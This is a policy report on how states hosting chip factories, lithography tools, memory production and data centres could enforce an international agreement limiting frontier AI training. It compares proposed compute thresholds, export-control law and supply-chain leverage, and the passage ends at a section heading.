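# Third countries that host chips, data centres and energy: their role in enforcing an AI development agreement

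## What an AI development agreement would control, and which states count as third countries

An artificial intelligence (AI) development agreement is an international agreement that limits or sets conditions on the training of the most capable AI systems. In training, a developer produces a model by running enormous numbers of calculations over data. Most proposals have two core parties, the United States and China, whose AI development the agreement would chiefly restrain. Every other state is a third country, whether or not it joins. Some third countries matter far more than their own AI industries would suggest, because they make chips or chipmaking machines, or have data centres and power stations on their soil. These are host states, meaning states with legal authority over a factory, data centre, power supply, source of materials or port that AI computing needs.

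No binding AI development agreement was in force in early December 2026, so evidence on how host states would behave under one is indirect. It comes from export controls, supply-chain coalitions, published drafts and older arms-control regimes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text. Its drafters, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task), possibly for decades, because they think it could end in human extinction. Other drafters would draw the line elsewhere, but they mostly rely on the same instrument, control of hardware.

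### Why the proposals regulate chips

AI improves through better algorithms and more computing capacity, or compute. Algorithms are hard to police because a researcher can memorise one and take it abroad. Scher and colleagues would still restrict some research, relying on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Compute is easier to police because it requires physical hardware. A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. These chips are expensive, and few firms can make them.

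Nobody has yet accounted for all of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones. This is a good result for researchers with no legal powers, but the chips without identified owners could still include a very large hidden cluster.

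Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs for monitors: tracking new chips from the factory to supervised sites, finding undeclared hardware, and making sure that supervised chips do no forbidden work. The first job depends on the states with the factories, and the other two depend on the states with the data centres.

Controlling a few factories would be much less effective if serious training moved onto consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. Koopmanschap and Barten leave this hardware out of scope and look only at AI accelerators, the specialised chips. They also point to low-bandwidth training, which lets scattered machines work on one model over slow connections, as a trend that makes any given limit harder to maintain.

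### From a chip design to a powered data centre

An AI accelerator designed by Nvidia, an American company, starts as a set of files. At this stage, the state that matters is the United States, a core party, because its law governs Nvidia.

The files go to TSMC in Taiwan, which fabricates almost all advanced logic chips (processors, as distinct from memory). TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers layer by layer, and for the finest layers it needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes those machines. Producing the chip therefore depends on both a fabrication state (Taiwan) and a toolmaking state (the Netherlands).

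The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory to supply the processor with data quickly enough. Manufacturers build this memory by stacking memory chips. Three firms produce it: SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American. TSMC then joins the processor and memory into one unit using its CoWoS packaging process, to which Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at comparable scale or yield.

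Assemblers mount the finished unit in a server. Freight companies then ship the server, sometimes through a transit state that neither made the chip nor will use it. Customs officers there may have the last chance to stop diversion, the movement of controlled goods from a permitted buyer or country to a forbidden one.

The server ends up in a data centre. Ten thousand H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick for other hardware) draw about 10 megawatts continuously, so the last host state in the chain is the one that issues the building permit and controls the grid connection. The user may be in another country, since remote access lets a company rent computing capacity in a foreign data centre without importing any chips.

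Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the chip supply chain is narrow enough for monitors to track production, and that in the worst case production of new chips could stop altogether. They expect the chain to stay narrow for some years. However, they assess only technical feasibility, and they note that legal, commercial and sovereignty issues may become obstacles sooner. These issues are most of the problem for third countries, because the governments of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to order a halt at a handful of factories, and they could refuse.

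### How large a training run the proposals would allow

A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which an agreement bans, licenses or monitors an activity. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a training run is measured by the total number it uses. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set numerical thresholds. They are the draft by Scher and colleagues and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

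The last column of the table is an illustration. It assumes that an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that a training run uses 40% of that.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on computing speed above | H100s that would reach the training ban in a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | no figure | about 1,000 |
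| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure | about 10,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | about 1 million |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | about 1 million |

The compute thresholds in the strictest and loosest proposed training bans differ by a factor of a thousand. The lowest, from Scher and colleagues, would forbid training runs as large as some that developers have already completed. They estimate that training used roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and roughly 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They chose a low threshold because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

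*A Narrow Path* is stricter than the training column alone suggests. On the same assumptions, a cluster running at its speed limit would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the speed limit would be the main restriction on training and the training ban would rarely matter. Under Aguirre's speed limit, the same run would take nine or ten months.

The threshold also determines how many countries matter to enforcement. A million H100s need about a gigawatt, which few places can host. A thousand need about one megawatt, which is ordinary for a commercial site. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s, or two standard servers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. These figures cover data centres of every kind, and the first is probably an undercount,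 but they still show that a lower threshold would cover many more sites. With a high threshold, enforcement would involve a few dozen governments at most (a safe guess), while a low one would bring in nearly every country with a university computing centre.

The parties would also have to lower the computing threshold over time. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computing, so a limit that covers the dangerous systems of one year will miss some of those built a few years later. Each time the parties lowered the threshold, the agreement would need the cooperation of more host states.

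### Where the United States and China stand

The two likeliest core parties have agreed to talk about AI. They have agreed to nothing that would limit training.

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, along with a channel for communicating about incidents. In separate announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council called it an AI dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

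Some of that was still open two months later. Ahead of the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued for working together to reduce risks, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described a dialogue in which the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct alert line. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that by then they had agreed in principle to explore a notification mechanism but had not decided its scope or how it would work.

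Xi used the meeting to call for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, the US broadcaster VOA reported. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report that Trump had discussed AI with Xi and that both leaders wanted regulations. This seems to conflict with his APEC remarks, though he may have meant domestic rules.

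Bessent said after the Shenzhen talks that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, which is the most concrete result of the meeting. VOA found that no written statement from the talks includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A training limit with inspectors would require much more of both governments than an oral understanding does. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and the 2026 summits give little reason to think it does now.

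The next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has told Fox News that Xi will attend, according to *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), from the Russian outlet aif.ru.

### Third countries, and what a treaty can ask of them

An agreement between only the United States and China would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, but the reasoning does not depend much on the exact figures, because chips that the two countries stop using for training can do the same work in another country.

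Which countries are "third" depends on who makes the agreement. The Netherlands would be an outsider to a US-Chinese deal. But if it joined South Korea and Japan in an agreement that set conditions on every chip and chipmaking machine they export, it would be a founder, and the United States and China would be outsiders even though the agreement was aimed at them. A state's position can also change after an agreement is made. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets up an executive council to govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. They expect that the council may later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development".

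Taiwan is hard to classify as a third country. It has the chip factories and packaging plants that monitors would want to inspect first, but China claims it as Chinese territory. According to Global Times, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". China seems unlikely to accept Taiwan as a co-signatory.

Treaty lawyers use "third state" more narrowly, for a state that is not a party to the treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state without its consent. A duty binds a third state only if the parties intend to create it and the third state expressly accepts it in writing (Article 35). After that, the parties generally cannot change the duty without the third state's consent (Article 37). For rights, Article 36 presumes the third state's assent until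 it indicates otherwise. A treaty rule can also bind third states that have not consented to the treaty if it becomes customary law (Article 38). That happens only when states in general follow the rule in the belief that the law requires them to, and no limit on AI training is close to meeting that condition.

A US-Chinese treaty could not, by itself, oblige the Dutch government to stop ASML's exports or a Gulf state to let inspectors into a data centre. The United States and China could still promise each other to sell nothing to countries that stay out of the treaty, and either can act under its own law. The US Commerce Department did this on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when it moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. The rule restricts what those data centres can offer their Chinese customers, and it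 does not depend on a treaty with their host countries.

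## How hosting a link in the supply chain turns into leverage

The American rule of 16 November can reach data centres abroad because their owners have no equal substitute for the chips inside. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Farrell and Newman, gave the now-standard explanation of this kind of power. A state weaponizes interdependence when it uses its authority over a central point in an economic network to coerce others who depend on that point.

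### Control of a hub

A network consists of nodes, such as banks, internet exchanges or factories, and the ties between them. Farrell and Newman argue that a few nodes in global networks tend to become hubs, because newcomers connect to the nodes that already give access to the most partners. Companies build hubs to save money, usually without thinking about what governments might do with them. By the time governments notice, leaving a hub is expensive unless everyone else leaves too.

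A state with authority over a hub can shut others out of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Bentham's proposed prison in which one guard could observe every cell. An AI development agreement could use both. A host state could refuse to supply chips to a violator, and monitors could use its records of orders and shipments to trace the chips it supplied to others.

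Dependence on a network is harder to escape than ordinary trade pressure between two countries. An importer that depends on one exporter can look for another, but a bank that loses access to a payment network loses access to everyone on it. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, gives this as the main reason for the difference.

Farrell and Newman's best example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Its founders put the headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. In 1992 an international anti-money-laundering body asked for SWIFT's records, and SWIFT refused. But SWIFT kept a duplicate of its records in Virginia, and when the US Treasury subpoenaed the data after the attacks of 11 September 2001, SWIFT handed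 it over.

The chokepoint came into use in 2012. A US Senate committee backed sanctions against SWIFT if it went on serving Iranian banks, the European Union (EU) barred it from serving the banks on the EU sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. In 2018 the United States wanted to cut Iran off again. The EU objected, but SWIFT disconnected the main Iranian institutions under threat of American sanctions. The host's government had helped to make the decision in 2012 but could not prevent it in 2018. The Netherlands and Taiwan could end up in the same position, because a host shares control of a hub with any power able to punish the firm that runs it.

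For Farrell and Newman, a state's leverage depends mainly on legal or physical authority over the hub. If several states share the hubs, they may have to act together. A state also needs domestic institutions that let it use its position. The EU, acting alone, had trouble using SWIFT as leverage because it had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office. The United States could read vast amounts of internet traffic but had few legal means to make its internet companies shut out other countries. For a chip host, the equivalent institutions are an export-licensing law, the power to demand a company's shipping records, and officials who can interpret them.

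### How well the theory fits chips

Officials in Washington liked the idea. One called it "a beautiful thing", according to Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, which is quoted in the Cato Institute's *The Dangers of Misunderstanding Economic Interdependence*. Drezner worries that people now apply the label to almost any economic pressure. He also doubts that controlling a hub wins a state as many concessions as it expects. When he wrote, American financial sanctions had not brought concessions from Iran or Venezuela, although the threat of penalties on European companies had worked against allies. He thinks control of a hub makes a state more likely to attempt coercion but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

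How much this matters depends on the agreement's aim. An agreement can keep chips from a violator even if the violator concedes nothing, but getting a government to admit inspectors requires a concession. Drezner's evidence on winning such concessions is discouraging, though less so for pressure on third countries, many of which are American allies.

A separate criticism, about physical goods, comes from *Weaponizing Interdependence & Global Value Chains* (2022), which examines two chokepoints that the United States used against Huawei: chip-design software and chipmaking equipment. It argues that mapping a network is not enough to judge how long such chokepoints will last. That depends on how suppliers and customers work together, how many leading firms dominate the chain, and what the companies want, which the controls themselves can change. *Technology and Economic Statecraft* adds that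 a supplier that works closely with its customers is very hard for an outsider to displace, though it concedes that this test predicts well only in certain industries.

Farrell and Newman had already excluded some goods from their theory, such as oil, which has too many sellers for any single point to control the market. Chips fall somewhere between oil and payment networks. A payment network becomes more useful with every bank that joins, but a lithography machine is no more useful because other factories own one. ASML and TSMC keep their positions mostly because their work is hard to replicate, so the criticism seems right for chips. For each host, the main question is how long the rest of the world would need to replace it.

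An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on security policy, argues that a state's leverage depends on whether its goods have substitutes, and that Taiwan's position is strong because of the whole production network behind TSMC. The volume of a state's trade is therefore a poor guide to its leverage. The production network also limits Taiwan, because its government could stop the world's supply of advanced chips but could not keep the supply going if the Dutch stopped providing chipmaking machines.

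### Sole suppliers and interchangeable sites

A host state has more leverage when other countries can't replace what it provides. A chapter on middle powers from Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes ASML's monopoly as a bargaining chip for the Netherlands. A chipmaker turned away by ASML can't get the same machine elsewhere. The chapter also describes how the United Arab Emirates obtained access to advanced American models by offering capital, energy and its geopolitical position. The Emirates would be easier to replace, since a developer they turned away could take its computing to another country with spare electricity.

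The number of countries that must cooperate to enforce the agreement depends on whether each is the sole supplier of an input or one of several possible hosts. Suppose chip production needs three inputs, each of which comes from a single country. Any one of those countries can stop production, so the agreement needs only one of them to cooperate. Now suppose a developer wants to do a forbidden training run, and five countries have data centres large enough for it. The developer needs only one of them, so the agreement needs all five to cooperate to prevent the run.

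The difference is large even when every host is fairly reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that each host cooperates with probability *p* = 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *n* hosts cooperates is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 0.999 for three sole suppliers. The probability that all *n* cooperate is *p*ⁿ, which is 0.59 for five data-centre hosts and only 0.12 for twenty.

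Making each host more reliable helps less than one might hope, because all twenty would cooperate with probability 0.9 only if each cooperated with a probability of about 0.995. With three sole suppliers, even if each had only a 0.5 probability of stopping production, the probability that at least one would stop would be 0.875.

A host that refuses to cooperate makes a violation possible, but one happens only if the host has enough chips and a developer is willing to risk using them. The lower the compute threshold, the more hosts have enough chips.

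Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives the standard economic treatment of the two cases. He studied public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they help to pay. Under the best-shot rule, the amount available to everyone equals the largest single contribution. Stopping chip production is like this, because one supplier's refusal is enough. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution. Denying a violator data-centre access is like this, because the violator can look for the most permissive host.

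Hirshleifer found that voluntary underprovision is worse under the best-shot rule, and much milder under the weakest-link rule, than it is for goods whose contributions simply add up. This appears at first to reverse the ranking above. Each sole supplier can hope that another will bear the cost of stopping production, so perhaps none will. A data-centre host cannot leave the job to others, because one lapse undoes everyone's work.

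But a host has this reason to do its part only if it wants the agreement to succeed. A host will rent to a violator if it earns more from doing so than it expects to lose from the violation. So his result is a good reason to doubt the 0.999, since sole suppliers may well wait for each other, but a weaker reason to be optimistic about the 0.12.

### When one great power presses every host

The calculation above assumes that hosts decide independently. They would not if the United States pressed them all at once, as it does with the rule of 16 November.

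Suppose, again with invented figures, that a great power presses the hosts to cooperate with probability 0.8, and that each host cooperates with probability 0.99 if pressed and 0.54 if not. Each host's overall probability of cooperating is still 0.9, but the hosts now tend to cooperate or refuse together. If their decisions were perfectly correlated, either all of them would cooperate or none would.

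| What enforcement needs | Hosts decide independently | One great power may press them all | Hosts move as a bloc |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one of three sole suppliers | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| All five interchangeable hosts | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| All twenty interchangeable hosts | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

Pressure from a single government helps enforcement most when many host countries must cooperate. It slightly weakens enforcement through sole suppliers, because if that government decides not to press them, the agreement can lose the cooperation of all three at once. An agreement that depends on dozens of data-centre hosts therefore depends heavily on the government pressing them, and most of the improvement in enforcement disappears if that government loses interest.

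Hosts can also divide over whether to cooperate. If China offered better terms to any host that resisted American pressure, the pressure would probably lead some hosts to cooperate and China's offer would lead others to refuse. Competition adds to the division, because if nineteen out of twenty hosts turn a violator away, the last can charge it more.

### Counting who can stop production

Bromley (2026) points out in *Critical Conditions* that lists of chokepoints are easy to make but do not show which chokepoints matter more than others or how likely anyone is to use them. The Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power that Lionel Penrose introduced in 1946 and John Banzhaf reinvented in 1965, helps show which ones matter more. It counts how often a member of a group is critical, meaning that the group would succeed with that member and fail without it. Each member's score is its share of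 all the times any member is critical.

Imagine a supply chain that needs state A, state B, and either C or D. A might make the lithography machines and B the processors, while C and D both finish the chips. Three combinations of states can produce chips:

- A, B and C, where all three are critical
- A, B and D, where all three are critical
- A, B, C and D, where only A and B are critical, since C and D can each cover for the other.

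A and B are critical three times each, and C and D once each, for a total of eight critical positions. The index is therefore 3/8 each for A and B, and 1/8 each for C and D. C and D do the same work, and together they are as necessary as A, but each scores less because the other can replace it.

Suppose a fifth state, E, learns to make A's machines. The chain now needs B, either A or E, and either C or D, so nine combinations of states can produce chips. B is critical in all nine, while each of the other four states is critical in three. A's index falls from 3/8 to 1/7, and B's rises from 3/8 to 3/7 even though B itself has not changed. A sole supplier's index therefore rises when other links in the chain gain competitors and falls when its own link does.

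The index gives every combination of states equal weight, as if each state decided by tossing a coin, but Dutch and Taiwanese policy is not made that way. It also treats a state as either able or unable to complete the chain, though it may control only part of the supply. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at about 90%. A halt in Taiwan would remove most of the world's output, but the remaining tenth would be far more than a low compute threshold allows.

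### Replacement time, stockpiles and the cost to the host

A's index fell the moment E could make the machines. In reality that moment might be many years away, and in the meantime A would keep its full leverage. Customers, for their part, can get through some of the wait on stock. If they hold eight months' supply and need five years to build a substitute, a cut-off stops production for four years and four months. If the substitute takes only six months, production never stops. (These figures are invented.)

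How quickly a cutoff takes effect depends on the stock that remains at each link in the chain. If a toolmaking state refuses to supply more lithography machines, chip factories can keep using the ones they have, so the refusal takes effect slowly. A state that orders its chip factories to stop cuts off the flow of new chips as soon as work in progress runs out. Neither measure removes the chips already in data centres.

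*Article VI*, a draft treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. Chips have a useful life of only a few years, but once the equipment is installed, a factory can keep producing them for many more. The drafters are particularly worried about a country that joins the treaty, builds up a chip industry with imported equipment, and then withdraws.

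China's attempt to replace foreign chips gives some idea of how long replacement takes. David Feith, who argues for export controls, said in 2026 testimony that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He cited estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that American production in 2026 would equal about 6.89 million B300s (a recent Nvidia chip), while Huawei's would equal 62,000 to 160,000. Feith's side has an interest in showing that controls work, but the estimates would have to be badly wrong for Huawei to be an equal substitute.

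A country may not need an equal substitute, though. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI further, which is compatible with Feith's numbers. The strictest training ban among the published proposals has a threshold equivalent to about 1,000 H100s running for a month, and a B300 is much more powerful than an H100. Even at the lower estimate, Huawei's output would be enough for dozens of forbidden runs at once. Output equal to 1% of American production is plenty for breaking a strict treaty, even though it would be a poor substitute for a country competing economically. Replacement time is therefore much shorter under a strict agreement than under a loose one.

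Using a chokepoint can also cause a country to lose it sooner. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) describes how Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by building up domestic producers. Drezner writes that China held back rare-earth exports during a dispute with Japan in 2010, apparently with success, but that this weakened its long-term ability to do so again. Farrell and Newman report that an American ban on supplying the Chinese telecoms company ZTE led China's government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

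A host can lose leverage without acting, if customers fear that it might act and start preparing. Drezner says that many attempts at this kind of coercion failed for that reason. He also notes that technologies with very large fixed costs are harder to disrupt, which favours the chip hosts. Replacing ASML's machines would be a far bigger undertaking than developing the new chemical producers that South Korea needed, and it could take a long time even if a government badly wanted it.

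Host governments have a reason to hesitate, because they know that by halting supply they would lose sales immediately and could lose customers permanently. Whether a particular government would accept these losses depends on what it receives in return and what it fears from the violation.

### Halting production and tracking it

An agreement could stop the production of new AI chips, or it could allow production and track every chip. The two policies require the cooperation of different states.

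A halt needs one state that nobody can replace. In the chain described above, A or B could cause one alone, though A's refusal would work slowly. C and D would have to act together. Monitoring would also be fairly simple, because any new chip would be evidence of a violation.

Tracking is more demanding, because every state where finished chips leave a factory has to report them. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the rule that monitors must verify all computing capacity above the threshold, and a chip missing from the records could be part of a hidden cluster. If D finishes chips and keeps no records, complete records from A, B and C are not enough. A can count machines, and B can count the processors it ships to D, but neither can see where D's finished chips go.

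If complete tracking requires reports from both C and D, each of them scores 1/2 on the Banzhaf index, and A and B score zero. D had only an eighth of the power over production, but it has a veto under a tracking regime. A small producer with little leverage over the chip supply could therefore become one of the most important states in the agreement.

Compliance would also require considerable paperwork, and a willing state could fail for lack of trained officials. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a register would list the location, type, quantity and available serial numbers of all chips in monitored clusters, together with the equipment connecting them. Governments would give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within their own borders. Broken chips would count as working until the agreement's technical body arranged for their destruction to be certified. Holdings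 of fewer than 16 H100-equivalents could stay outside the declared sites, but their owners could not link them into larger clusters or rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring.

Even a 1% gap in recording the American output in Feith's figures would leave about 69,000 B300-equivalents unaccounted for in a single year. Searching for them afterwards is a poor fallback. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves, because an undeclared data centre is likely to be difficult to find.

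Chokepoint states can help with this problem, since A or B could refuse to supply C and D unless both keep proper records. *Article VI* similarly allows sales of chips and chipmaking equipment only to parties, which gives other countries a reason to join. The condition could extend to data-centre hosts, which also need new chips. Twenty hosts that might have decided separately would then face the same choice, much as they would under pressure from a great power. The threat would be weakest against a host that already had enough chips for a forbidden run, and it would depend on A or B being willing to lose a customer.

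## States that make chips and chip-making machines

The closest real equivalents of states A and B are the Netherlands, where ASML makes lithography machines, and Taiwan, where TSMC makes processors. South Korea has two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory. Japan makes other chipmaking equipment and many of the chemicals. TSMC's share in the table is the United Nations' figure from 2025, and most of the timings are rough estimates.

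| Host | Market position | What stops if it withholds supply, and when | What its companies' records would reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | Only maker of the most advanced lithography machines | New production lines, as soon as customers run out of spare machines; existing lines suffer after a year or more without servicing | Where each machine is, and roughly how hard it works |
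| Taiwan | About 90% of the most advanced chips | Most new AI chips, within a few months | Who ordered each design, and how many chips they received |
| South Korea | Two of three makers of high-bandwidth memory | Most new AI chips, once packagers use up their stocks of memory | How much memory went to each customer |
| Japan | Strong in several machines and chemicals, with rivals in most | Advanced production, within months for some chemicals and more slowly for machines | How much each factory consumes |

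### ASML's machines, new and old

ASML sells two kinds of lithography machine. Its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest details. Its older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of a longer wavelength. Factories can still make advanced chips with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slow and ruins many chips. ASML also makes most DUV machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, though Nikon of Japan makes a competing model.

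The Dutch government has barred sales of EUV machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it added the best DUV machines. Chinese companies bought large numbers of the machines they could still get, and their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that the number of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340. Two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A complete ban on sales would therefore have little effect on those two companies before about 2029.

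A ban on servicing would work sooner because it affects machines customers already own. ASML and Tokyo Electron, a large Japanese toolmaker, keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns. American rules stop American toolmakers from doing this at advanced Chinese factories. Dutch and Japanese rules still allow it, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains.

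Nobody is sure how long the machines would last without this help. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the machines would all be useless within a year, while IO+ expects yields (the share of chips that work) to decline within 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk itself doubts that the factories would stop, because most of the engineers are Chinese, and ASML and Tokyo Electron hired them locally or through subcontractors. If the foreign companies left, the engineers could stay and do the same work for better pay.

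Parts would be a bigger problem. A DUV machine gets its light from a laser that wears out, and replacements usually come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. Output would probably begin to decline after about a year, and would do so unevenly as factories took parts from some machines to keep others running.

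Withdrawing the engineers would also deprive an agreement's monitors of information. ASML knows where its machines are, and its service records should show roughly how heavily each one is used, since lasers wear out with use. Nobody would update those records after ASML left. Hindustan Times cites a pseudonymous lithography specialist who expects that the machines would then pass to a Chinese company, Shanghai Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. Threatening to stop servicing would therefore help monitors more than stopping, at least while the country still lets ASML in.

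Restricting DUV machines would also harm industries other than AI. China uses them to make about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. EUV machines have a narrower range of uses, so an agreement could restrict them with much less harm.

### Processors, memory and chemicals

An advanced processor spends roughly three months in the factory. If TSMC started no new ones, customers would keep receiving chips for about that long, plus packaging time. Customers would notice within days if Taiwan's customs officers blocked exports of finished chips.

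Monitors could learn from TSMC's order books who ordered each design and how many chips TSMC delivered. The books would be less useful for working out what a design can do, because foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, often don't know this themselves. Contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse its customer's design file, according to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), an export control rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Even with the file, it can be hard to judge how powerful the finished chip will be.

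South Korea could not stop AI chip production by itself, because Micron would still make high-bandwidth memory in other countries. But Micron could not quickly replace both SK Hynix and Samsung, so output would fall sharply once packagers had used up their stocks.

Korean sales records would be a good check on everyone else's, since most of this memory goes into AI accelerators. Suppose each accelerator uses eight stacks of memory. If the memory makers delivered 8.4 million stacks in a year and the packagers reported one million accelerators, 400,000 stacks would be missing, enough for another 50,000 accelerators. Some would be in warehouses or defective, but the packagers would have to account for them.

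Japan's position varies by product. Tokyo Electron is strong in etching machines, which carve patterns into a wafer, and deposition machines, which add layers of material. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese versions of both are at or near the level that advanced chips require, although they may be slower and Chinese companies could not quickly build enough of them.

Japan's chemicals would give it faster leverage. The light-sensitive coatings that lithography requires keep only for months, so a factory cannot build up a long reserve. But customers have known the risk since Japan restricted such exports to South Korea in 2019, and this pressure may work only once on any customer.

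### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

All four hosts have export laws of their own. The United States can also restrict what their companies sell, because it claims authority over foreign goods that depend on American technology. It does this through the foreign direct product rule. For an AI chip that a customer orders from TSMC, the rule works like this:

1. The chip must have the required link to American technology. It has one if it is the direct product of controlled American technology or software, or if a major component of the factory, such as a machine on the production line, is itself a direct product of such technology.
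2. The chip must also be of a controlled type, which for AI chips depends mainly on performance.
3. A chip that meets both conditions is subject to American export law wherever it goes. BIS kept this worldwide scope in its rule of 16 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.
4. TSMC must then work out whether the destination, the customer or the intended use triggers a licence requirement. If so, and BIS refuses the licence, TSMC breaks American law by shipping the chip, even if the chip has never been in the United States.
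5. The chip remains subject to the rule after someone builds it into a server, so the next seller has to make the same checks.

BIS considers it extremely difficult to make chips of this class without American technology, software or tools, so nearly all of them meet the first condition. According to ChinaTalk, a company that ignored the rule could face fines, seizure of its assets and the loss of American technology. TSMC and ASML rely on American suppliers, so losing American technology would hurt them more than the other penalties.

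An older rule depends instead on how much of a product's content is American. During Trump's first term, a Chinese customer was due to receive an EUV machine whose American content fell below the threshold, so Washington could not simply block the sale. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed and the machine was never shipped. This account comes from *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X that argues for preserving Trump's freedom to negotiate.

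Washington has since become less dependent on this kind of persuasion. It used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei in 2020. In December 2024 it claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made goods and added controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). The equipment controls exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan, which already had their own.

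### Dutch and Japanese controls, and the MATCH Act

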